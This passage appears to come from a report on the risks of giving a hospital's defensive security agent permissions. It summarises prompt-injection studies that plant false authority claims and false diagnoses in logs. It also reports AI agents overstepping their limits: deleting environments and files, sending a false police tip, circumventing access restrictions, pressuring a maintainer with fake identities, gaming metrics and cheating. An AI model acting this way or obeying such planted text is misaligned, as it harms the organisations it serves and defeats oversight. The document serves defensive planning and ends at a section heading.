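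Some permissions allow more than their names suggest. Microsoft's "basic" level of remote access includes downloading files. According to Microsoft's *Create and manage roles for role-based access control*, the permission to manage security settings covers suppressing alerts, removing devices from monitoring and editing lists of blocked items. If the hospital granted the agent that permission to block a malicious address, the agent could also suppress alerts. Swimlane's *Microsoft Defender*, a guide to connecting automation software to Microsoft's product, lists separate permissions for blocked items and for removing devices. The hospital may therefore be able to grant narrower permissions if the agent connects as an application.

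Giving the agent a dedicated identity may make it harder to limit which machines it can isolate. When an agent uses a user's credentials, Microsoft lets it isolate only machines in device groups that the user may access. Microsoft mentions this limit only for user credentials, so before choosing a dedicated identity, the hospital should find out whether it can restrict that identity to, say, office desktops.

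Elastic's list also includes permissions that the hospital might overlook. One controls which addresses an isolated machine may still contact, and a wrong entry could let the machine keep communicating with an attacker. Another controls which events the system doesn't store, and investigators cannot recover those events. A separate permission lets an account view the history of response actions. Elastic recommends granting it with every permission to take those actions, because an account without it can start an action but cannot see the result.

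OWASP published its ten risk categories for AI agents in December 2025. The categories are based on how agents fail, so one category can involve many permissions. The definitions follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, and the last column applies them to the hospital.

| OWASP category | What goes wrong | Permissions concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions redirect the agent | All |
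| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | All, above all those that change systems |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Inherited or delegated credentials allow unauthorised actions | Searching logs, reading files |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Someone tampers with an outside tool, plugin or update | Adding tools (not listed) |
| Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or runs has unintended effects | Running commands |
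| Memory and context poisoning | False stored information biases later decisions | Writing to memory (not listed) |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | Messaging other agents (not listed) |
| Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents and systems | Isolation, firewall and detection rules |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | Any that needs approval |
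| Rogue agents | An agent drifts or falls under someone's control and acts outside its scope | All |

The comparison shows that the hospital should add three rows, for installing new tools, writing to the agent's memory and sending messages to other agents. These actions don't change any computer on the wards, but each can change what the agent does later.

The evidence for OWASP's categories is uneven. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote in their announcement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, that the risks were not theoretical, but they named an example for only six of the ten. They gave none for cascading failures, the category closest to the hospital's mass isolation. The categories are useful for finding missing rows, but the hospital cannot use them to estimate how likely each failure is.

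The list also needs updating. OpenAI warns that a connection that is read-only today may be able to write after an update. Old permissions can also remain, as they did when Elastic introduced finer permissions and users who already had the all-powerful "superuser" role kept it. The hospital should therefore list what the agent's account can actually do.

### How easily each permission turns to harm

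Permissions to isolate a machine, stop a process, disable an account or block an address can do harm in their normal use if the target is wrong. A request to isolate the patient-record server differs from a request to isolate an infected laptop only in the name of the machine. Anyone who can influence the agent's choice of target can cause an outage, and so can an agent that chooses badly. Permission to run arbitrary commands is at least as easy to misuse, and it can also expose data if the machine has an outside connection.

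Permission to search logs or read files can lead to exfiltration only if the data has a way out. An outsider who plants text in an email does not see the agent's answers, so the agent must be able to send the data out itself. A thief with the agent's token may receive the search results directly, and a curious technician can read them on the screen. Removing the agent's email and web access would therefore help against planted text but do little about the thief or the technician. Credentials found in the logs are useful only if they still work and the finder can reach the systems they open.

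Permission to change detection rules mostly does harm by helping to hide another attack, but it can cause disruption directly if it also covers blocking programs. Elastic's blocklist, for instance, prevents named applications from running, so one wrong entry could stop the patient-record program on every computer it covers. A firewall permission could be used to block the laboratory's address, which would cause trouble at once, or to open a new path out, which would leak nothing until someone, or the agent, sent data through it.

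## How outsiders can steer a defensive agent

The hospital's patient portal records the username typed in every login attempt, even if no such user exists. The web server records the address each visitor requested and the browser they claimed to be using. The sender of an email writes its subject line and can forge much of the rest. Outsiders can therefore put their own text into the hospital's records without breaking into anything. A defensive agent has to read that text, because it may be the only evidence of an attack.

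Prompt injection threatens any agent that reads outside material, but it is easier against agents that do security work. An attacker who wants to mislead an agent that summarises web pages must first get it to open a particular page, whereas defenders deliberately record suspicious traffic. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single request can carry both the attack and an instruction to overlook it. More detailed logging doesn't solve this, because it also stores more of the attacker's text.

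### Agents that only give advice

Pandey and Bhujang tested one small, older model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, without any tools. It had three tasks: labelling log entries as harmless or malicious, summarising them, and recommending a response. The planted text came in four kinds:

- blunt orders to disregard earlier instructions
- false claims of authority
- imitations of the log's own structure or of an analyst's notes
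- text made to look encoded

Combining these with the three tasks and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions. Each used 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks and carried planted text.

Blunt orders and encoded-looking text never got the model to label an attack as harmless. Without a defence, false claims of authority did so for 68% of attacks. Summaries were the weakest point. Without a defence, imitated structure spoiled 96% of them. The model rarely called the attack harmless outright, but it left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was needed. A monitor that looked only for attacks labelled harmless would have missed nearly all of these summaries. At the hospital, an analyst who relied on a morning summary might never learn that there was anything to investigate.

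The simplest defence marked each field of the log as untrusted data and told the model so. Of the other two, one added a filter that removed suspicious keywords, and the other added a limit on the answers the model could give. The table shows how often the planted text succeeded, averaged over all four kinds.

| Defence | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 38% | 21% | 26.6% |
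| Fields marked as untrusted | 8% | 31% | 13% | 17.3% |
| Marked, suspicious keywords removed | 11% | 19% | 9% | 13.2% |
| Marked, answers limited to a fixed set | 12% | 16% | 8% | 11.8% |

These averages make the model look safer than it was, because two of the four kinds of text hardly ever worked even without a defence. A competent attacker would use the other two, false authority and imitated structure, whose average success fell from about 51% without a defence to about 24% with one.

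The defence with the best average was also not the best against every attack. False claims of authority corrupted 33% of labels when the model had to choose from fixed answers, but 15% when the fields were marked as untrusted. Pandey and Bhujang argue that a limit on answers takes effect only after the model has read the false claim and given it weight.

The study also included a simple simulator based on earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that blunt orders would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended model labelling logs, but none did. Findings about prompt injection, including this study's, go out of date quickly.

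### Agents that can run commands

An agent with tools can do more damage than a misleading summary. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. The agents could read logs and issue commands, but the test system intercepted the commands before they took effect. Shah wrote 32 planted texts and ran each one five times, for 160 trials per model. In the main trials, Shah told the agent that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. In another set, Shah told it to report its findings without making any fixes.

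| Model | Ran the planted command verbatim | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command when told not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
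| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied a planted command, and it recognised the planted text as an injection in 115 of its 160 trials. In 31 trials, it still issued dangerous commands that it had come up with itself while investigating or repairing the fault described in the log. Shah concludes that the planted text influenced it anyway, and this is supported by the fact that the model issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials on harmless logs. The count is rough because dangerous commands were identified by matching text patterns, and some of the 31 may have been reasonable steps. But an agent can reject an attacker's command and still believe the attacker's account of what is wrong. At the hospital, an agent might refuse a planted order to shut down a server, then isolate the server because the same text convinced it that the machine was infected.

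Models sometimes recognised an attack and still carried out part of it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the obviously malicious part, but ran the rest, which changed a setting on what the test presented as a production system.

The instruction not to act worked well for seven of the eight models, but Llama 3.3 70B still ran the planted command in 48 of 160 trials. The agents in these trials still had the tools for running commands, so the safeguard depended on the model following the instruction. If the hospital wants an agent that only investigates, withholding permission to make changes is safer than instructing it not to make them.

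Shah's agents could issue any command, and he treats his results as an upper limit for products with narrower tools. He wrote all the planted texts, so they may be more or less persuasive than those of real attackers.

### Plausible but false diagnoses

GPT-4o resisted one of Shah's blunt texts in all five trials, but all five times it followed another text that looked like an official repair procedure. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) had already presented an attack based on this weakness. It targeted operations agents, which diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. The researchers caused errors from outside so that the system's telemetry would contain their text. The text offered a false explanation of the fault and a harmful repair, rather than an order to the agent.

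They tested this on three applications, with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful goals, such as getting the agent to replace a program with an older version with known weaknesses. Across 180 trials, the agent proposed the attacker's repair 90% of the time. Even GPT-4.1 in the more careful design did so in 82% of trials. These figures count proposals, which a human reviewer might still have rejected.

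For comparison, Pasquini and colleagues ran ten ordinary injections, the kind that tell a model to ignore its instructions, in the setting where their own attack had worked best. All ten failed. In more than half of those runs, the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures.

The agents also made the false diagnoses more convincing. In one example, the agent looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not supplied, and added it to the attacker's explanation. An engineer who checked the version would find that it was correct and might trust the rest of the explanation.

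The same researchers built a defence that finds the parts of the telemetry that outsiders can write and replaces them with neutral labels before the agent reads them. When they repeated the attacks, none succeeded. The defence did little harm to ordinary work. In 36 runs on simulated faults, the agent succeeded 17 times with it and 18 times without it.

An agent can diagnose a misconfigured port without seeing what visitors typed, but a security agent investigating an attack on the hospital's portal might lose its main evidence without that text. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to work on security agents too, since these read similar telemetry in a similar way, but did not test any.

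### What filters catch

Several companies sell filters that scan text for injections before a model reads it. Shah tested four filters on his 32 texts. Microsoft's caught one, Google's caught none, and an open-source classifier caught one and wrongly flagged a harmless log. Amazon's never examined the logs because it did not inspect the results of an agent's tools. Shah reports that the filters detected the same texts when he took them out of their log entries. He thinks the surrounding timestamps and service names made the text look like routine operational material.

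Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with different texts. The filters from Microsoft and Meta caught none of the researchers' false diagnoses, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three flagged any harmless text, so a hospital using them would see few false alarms and could easily conclude that they worked.

In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) report a much better result for a filter adapted to security logs. The filter uses a language model to distinguish entries that merely describe an attack from those that contain an attacker's instructions. It caught 94.5% of 200 planted texts, whereas the unprotected model recognised 25.0%, and it blocked only one of 1,000 harmless log entries. But the researchers built the planted texts from general collections of requests that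 a model ought to refuse, disguised as log entries. Such requests look out of place in a log, unlike a false diagnosis, which is written to fit in. The result therefore doesn't show that the filter would have caught the texts that worked for Shah or for Pasquini and colleagues.

The filter also increased the median request time from 0.3 seconds to about 14 seconds on a single Apple computer. That may be acceptable for a few serious alerts an hour, and faster hardware would help, but the hospital could not put every log entry through the filter at that speed.

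### What newer models change

The studies of logs and telemetry used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones are much better at resisting crude attacks. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In one set of tasks, the models answered questions about documents or summarised them, and the researchers made up to three attempts to mislead the model on each task. Planted instructions unrelated to the user's request succeeded on 0.4% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.4% with Claude Opus 5 and 0.3% with Gemini 3.7 Flash.

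The researchers then planted text that asked for a nearly correct answer, such as the right announcement with the wrong starting time. The success rate rose to 33.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 9.6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the seven models worked as agents with tools on two sets of tasks, text that asked for a plausible wrong step succeeded 7.5% to 43.4% of the time, depending on the model and the set. The three models named here ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, which may have made them easier to mislead.

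Newer models are not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of agents that read planted text, includes GPT-4o-mini, the model that Pandey and Bhujang used. Attacks compromised GPT-4o-mini in 33.8% of runs, GPT-5 in 26.3% and GPT-5.4 in 12.6%. But they compromised GPT-5-Nano, which is smaller than GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, in only 8.4%.

A model can also resist one kind of attack and be vulnerable to another, so the hospital can't pick the safest model from a single score. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) used another AI model as the attacker. Its false claims of authority succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 47 of 60 trials, against GPT-5.4 in one and against Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Its attempts to extract a secret the target was supposed to protect succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 38 of 60 trials, against GPT-5.4 in 14 and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12.

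Gong and colleagues did not use security logs, so their exact rates do not apply to the hospital's agent. The pattern probably does, since studies with different models and tasks also found that blunt orders now rarely work, while text that fits the task works often enough to plan for. An attacker can also keep trying with almost no effort. If each planted text had an independent 1% chance of misleading the agent, 100 log entries would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that resists a text once will probably resist it again, but an attacker can vary the text.

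### Real attacks and the claim about 90 organisations

In February, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that attackers had injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations. The full account in its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) does not describe outsiders steering defensive agents on a large scale.

In August 2025, an attacker uploaded malicious versions of Nx, a system for building software, to the public code library npm. These versions searched the victim's computer for AI command-line tools, such as Claude and Gemini, and used them to generate commands for stealing login credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the malicious code.

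The tools were general AI assistants that programmers run on their own machines, and none of the 90 cases is described as involving a defensive agent. The attacker did not need to hide text in a log, because the malicious code was already running on the computer and could prompt the assistant directly. The figure counts customers who ran the code, and the AI tools may not have produced working commands for the attacker in every case.

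The same report describes a smaller case, closer to the hospital's situation, in which attackers hid text in a phishing email to confuse an AI system that sorted incoming mail and help the message get past it. CrowdStrike says such techniques have not yet worked consistently on a large scale. The public evidence for injection against defensive agents therefore comes mostly from experiments, although successful attacks may have gone unnoticed.

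### Stealing the agent's credentials

Stolen credentials let an outsider bypass the model. CrowdStrike reports that since April 2025, many attackers have exploited a flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI agents. They used it to keep access to the systems they broke into, obtain credentials and install malware, including ransomware.

CrowdStrike does not say which systems those credentials opened, and Langflow is a general platform, so this is not a documented theft from a defensive agent. But it shows why the platform an agent runs on needs as much protection as the agent. An agent that searches logs and isolates machines needs credentials for both jobs, and the software that runs it must be able to use them. If the hospital's agent ran on such a platform, a flaw there could expose every credential the agent used, even if the agent had never read any malicious text.

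CrowdStrike also left cloud credentials in a public code repository to see what thieves would do with them. One thief explored what the account could do and then tried to use a Claude model through it in seven regions of the cloud service. Stolen credentials can also let an outsider use an AI model at the victim's expense.

### Tampering with the agent's software

Agents reach other systems through connectors, small programs that turn the model's requests into actions. Postmark, an email service, offers one that lets agents send email and look up statistics. According to CrowdStrike, attackers published a copy in the third quarter of 2025 that worked almost the same way but also forwarded users' emails to an address they controlled.

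An agent with a tampered connector could do exactly what its user wanted and still leak everything it sent through that connector. The model would receive no hostile text. If the hospital installed a tampered connector for its ticketing system, an outsider could receive every incident report the agent filed. A log of the agent's decisions would show nothing wrong, though a record of network connections kept elsewhere might show the extra traffic.

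Attackers can also tamper with the files an agent uses. *APEX-Harm* (2026) tested agents in shared workspaces, where an attacker could plant text or replace a script the agent needed for its task. Several models were highly resistant to planted text, but attacks using replaced scripts succeeded in 81–84% of trials on average, and in every trial with GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had usually run the script without reading it.

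This matters for any hospital that lets its agent run scripts from a library, even if the agent cannot write its own. Microsoft's signature check on PowerShell scripts would stop an altered script from running, unless the attacker could sign it.

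## How agents overstep without an attacker

A defensive agent can damage the hospital's systems even when nobody has planted text in its logs, stolen its token or tampered with its software. It might read a record of an old repair, mistake it for an instruction and carry out the repair again. If asked to "deal with" one suspicious login, it might disable every account on the ward. It might also run into a restriction halfway through a job and look for another way to finish. Most of the evidence comes from cloud repairs, web browsing and offensive security tests, so the exact rates do not apply to the hospital's agent.

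### Taking a record for an order

Ten of the logs in Shah's test of cloud-repair agents contained no planted text. They recorded realistic faults. Some described incidents that engineers had already resolved and included the repair steps, so that Shah could test whether a model would repeat them. He ran each log five times on each of the eight models, for 50 trials per model. The filters in his test recorded what they detected but blocked nothing, though no command took effect. The table shows how often each model issued a dangerous command.

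| Model | Told it could fix problems | Told to carry out fixes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 18% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 4% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 Coder Next | 0% | 0% |

With so few trials, differences of a few points mean little. Some of the commands may also have been sensible repairs that Shah's text patterns wrongly flagged. Still, 22 dangerous commands in 50 trials is a lot when nobody had tampered with the logs.

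Resisting attackers and leaving healthy systems alone seem to be different skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro issued dangerous commands in 88% of the trials with planted text but in only one of the 50 without it. Claude Opus 4.6 issued them about as often without an attacker (18%) as with one (16%), even though it recognised the planted text as an injection in 128 of 160 trials. If the hospital chose a model by its prompt injection score alone, it could end up with one that tries to repair healthy systems on its own initiative.

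When Shah told the agents to report their findings without fixing anything, none of the eight issued a dangerous command on the harmless logs. With the same instruction, Llama still obeyed planted commands in 30% of trials. Such an instruction may therefore work well against an agent's honest mistakes but poorly against an attacker.

### Following a loose task too far

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then performed them, and one page had a police tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything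 destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

An Anthropic model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police. The model was not doing security work, but it had live access to the internet. The tip landed in spam and no detective acted on it. The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

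Instructions that list what an agent must not do permit any harmful action their author forgot to include. For example, a hospital might tell its agent to contain threats without deleting files or shutting down patient-record servers. The agent could follow those instructions and still disable the account that the laboratory equipment uses to send in its results.

A more damaging mistake interrupted an Amazon service in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, change a live system, and that the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The newspaper said the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon publicly confirmed that it affected one service in one region, a tool customers use to track their cloud spending. The company blamed misconfigured access controls rather than the AI, and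 said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Kiro was doing software engineering, but a defensive agent that repairs or patches the hospital's servers would need comparable rights.

Testers can reproduce this kind of mistake. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario from the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software components. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

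### Getting around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models ran commands on an outside server and worked around restrictions on the data and web pages they could reach. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

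Anthropic considers those cases much less severe than four incidents it had disclosed earlier, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that all four happened in offensive security exercises, where the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In some of the incidents, the models tried to stop the task. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. It believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to carry out a cyberattack.

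The most serious public case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran an offensive security exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions in 10 of those runs that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs as affected. In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

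AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to keep away from outsiders, because it had not thought this necessary. In several runs, an error in the task description led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the exercise. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the agent also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed.

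Defensive work also includes near-impossible tasks. If the hospital told its agent to close a weakness on a scanner whose manufacturer had not released a patch, the agent could report that it failed, or it could take the scanner off the network and report the weakness closed.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) argues for looking beyond the test itself because models increasingly carry out long tasks without human supervision. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges, again with the cyber filters off, to find out how widespread the behaviour was. The study measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when a model did not, examined the explanation in its reasoning.

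| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

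GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that holds back mainly for practical reasons may go ahead when there is less in its way. A defensive agent with administrator rights would face few obstacles.

The low rates of the newest Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. These models identified the challenge as a possible test of their conduct far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Their low rates may therefore reflect better behavior or just better detection of tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful on a real network, because it concluded in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated.

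Järviniemi and colleagues also replayed the original incident in simulation with changes to Mythos 5's notes. Once the notes contained enough evidence, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. It continued anyway in every run they observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack to the notes, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The model might have given the instruction more weight if it had come from the user or the system's operator, as it normally would. The hospital still can't find out what an agent will do by asking it whether an action is allowed.

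### How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks

Gray Swan tests for a milder form of the same behaviour by measuring how often an agent cheats to finish a task, for example by tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. The 25 scenarios are ordinary tasks, not security operations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also reports that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for the answers to a test.

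The choice of model matters, since the worst model in this group cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Two models from the same company can also differ widely, so the vendor's name is not enough to judge a model by. A hospital should want to know if a vendor switches its product to a cheaper model.

Security tasks may bring out more cheating than ordinary ones. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that UK AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic offensive security tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules. GPT-5.4 did so in about 14% of cases. That figure isn't comparable with Gray Swan's, which came from a different test of newer models. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

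A defensive agent can meet an easily measured target without making systems safer. If a hospital judges its agent by the number of open alerts, the agent may close alerts without resolving the problems behind them. If the target is the number of unpatched machines, the agent can lower the count by removing a machine from the scanner's list instead of patching it.

### Authorised users with a false story

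A dishonest user can also misuse an agent that follows its instructions perfectly. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had told the model it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. They appeared to be ordinary customers and used a version on general sale, without the special arrangements that AISI had for its tests.

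A hospital technician misusing the hospital's own agent would have a more believable story than the group, which had no right to be in its victims' networks. Collecting files from a colleague's computer and disabling an account are normal tasks for a defensive agent, and "we are investigating a possible leak" is a normal reason for them. A model cannot tell from the request alone whether the reason is true. Filters that look for cyberattacks are also unlikely to help much, because the requests involve no attack tools.

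At Messer, Rhyne had to know how to schedule tasks across thousands of machines. With an agent, a less skilled technician with the same permissions could describe the result they wanted. But the agent might refuse, and its record of the conversation would be better evidence than a script the culprit could delete.

### Would a script have done the same?

In its reply, Amazon takes the view that agents add no new kind of risk, but inherit an organisation's existing access problems, which the organisation should fix. One way to test this view is to ask what a fixed script with the same permissions would have done in each case.

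| Failure | A fixed script with the same permissions |
|---|---|
| Dangerous commands after reading harmless logs | No, unless someone wrote it to run commands it found in logs |
| False tip to the police | Partly: a form-filling script could have sent something, but not an invented sighting |
| Deleted environment at Amazon | Only if its author had included the deletion |
| Deleted file in a shared store | Yes, if it removed the largest or oldest files |
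| Malicious code and fake identities in AISI's exercise | No |
| Technician with a grudge | Yes, as Rhyne's scheduled tasks did |

Amazon is right that every incident required access. Kiro could not have deleted an environment that its permissions did not cover, and AISI's agents could not have contacted anyone without an internet connection. Narrower permissions would have prevented or reduced the damage in every row of the table, whether or not an agent was involved.

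But programs differ in how much of their access they use. In the AISI case, a script with the same internet access would have downloaded the tools and stopped. The hospital probably has old maintenance scripts that run under accounts with far too many rights and have never caused trouble, but it can't use their record to predict what an agent would do with the same accounts.

A few clean test runs also prove less about an agent than about a script. AISI's agents overstepped in 10 of 122 runs. A reviewer who picked five of the 122 runs at random would have had a 65% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

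An agent's judgement can prevent some of the damage that a badly written script would cause. A clean-up script would delete the other team's file every time, while an agent could notice that someone was using it and ask first. Opus 5 turned down attacks in AISI's simulations because it judged them out of scope, which no script could have done. But the hospital would be relying on the agent's judgement wherever its permissions were wider than its job.

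## Limiting what the agent can read and do

The hospital needs limits that hold even when the agent's judgement is wrong. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a warning in the prompt does not remove the credentials, network routes or tools that determine how much damage a mistake can do. Reliable limits belong in account permissions, network settings and ordinary code that checks each request before it is carried out.

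### An identity of its own

The agent should have its own account, not shared with any person or other agent. Microsoft advises giving that account a named owner and a written statement of what the agent may do and why. If the agent misbehaves, the hospital can disable its account without locking out staff, and the logs show which actions were the agent's. Microsoft describes investigations that stall despite having logs, because nobody has settled whether the agent was acting under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of both.

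This takes some administrative work, since someone has to review the account and eventually delete it. The bigger problem is that the agent may have permissions that its users lack. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an insider who asks a patching agent to update every computer and delete the firewall logs at the same time. The insider has no special permissions, but the agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

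OpenAI recommends tying each task to both the agent and the person who started it. A log server could then refuse an agent's request to delete logs if that person isn't allowed to delete them. This doesn't help when an alert starts the task, because there is no person whose rights the server can check.

Permissions also tend to grow. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than the new job needs. Giving the agent a separate identity makes this easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

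### Less to read

Narrow read access limits what the agent can leak and how much of an attacker's text reaches the model. In Koutidis and colleagues' system, the model receives a structured summary of an incident and a redacted excerpt from the log. A filter also checks the model's answers for personal details, private network addresses and database connection details. The published tests measure how well the system recognises planted text, but not how much sensitive information this filter stops.

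An agent that sees too little makes worse decisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one organisation's report on a year of internal deployments, in which overly narrow permissions left agents working with incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. This is a single self-report, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. At the hospital, an agent that could not see usernames might miss that one account had logged in to 40 machines in a night.

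Replacing each name with a fixed code would let the agent follow an account across machines without learning whose it is. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) replaced email addresses, network addresses, host names and user identifiers in real incident records before publishing them. Two teams checked the results, partly by hand. The hospital could not check live logs this way. Automatic redaction will miss some secrets, such as a password that a nurse accidentally types into the username box.

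### Reading split from acting

The component that reads an attacker's text does not need credentials that let it change anything. Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and for fixing problems. The hospital could give one agent read-only access to search the logs, and let a separate component that never reads logs isolate machines.

The split fails if the reading agent sends the other component free text, because that text can contain planted instructions. The reading agent should instead send only fixed fields, such as an action, a target and an alert number. Microsoft adds that every receiving system should check permissions itself on each call rather than assume an earlier system did.

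The drawback is that the acting component cannot assess evidence it has not seen. If planted text has misled the reading agent, the acting component will receive a well-formed request for the wrong action.

### A closed action list

A closed action list is a fixed set of actions an agent may request, each carried out by separate code that checks the details. Koutidis and colleagues built their system around one. It works in six steps:

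1. Software on each computer sends records to a central server, which groups related events into an incident with the affected machine and a severity score.
2. A filter, which is itself a call to a language model, decides whether the incident text contains an attacker's instructions. If it does, the main model never sees the text.
3. The main model analyses the incident and returns one or more "intents". An intent names an action and a target, such as blocking a particular address.
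4. A second filter checks the answer for personal and network information.
5. The central server rejects any intent that is not on the list and any target in the wrong format. It inserts the target into a prewritten command for the machine's operating system, and the system checks that command for forbidden programs and dangerous patterns.
6. Software on the affected computer runs the command, and the server stores the command, the model's reasons and the result.

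The list has six intents: blocking an address, stopping a process, quarantining a file, deleting a file, disabling a user and running a script from the server's templates. In Shah's tests of cloud-repair agents, models often copied planted commands word for word. With this list, a model could not submit such a command, because it can only choose an intent and a target.

The list makes the agent less flexible. Koutidis and colleagues accept that their list favours containment, and that installing patches or undoing a configuration change would need either a longer list or a person's approval. The hospital would also have to adapt the list, because it omits machine isolation, which is the action the hospital wants most, and includes file deletion, which may be impossible to reverse. The script templates need care too, because a script that accepts flexible input gives the agent back much of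 the freedom that the list removed.

### How well the constrained system worked

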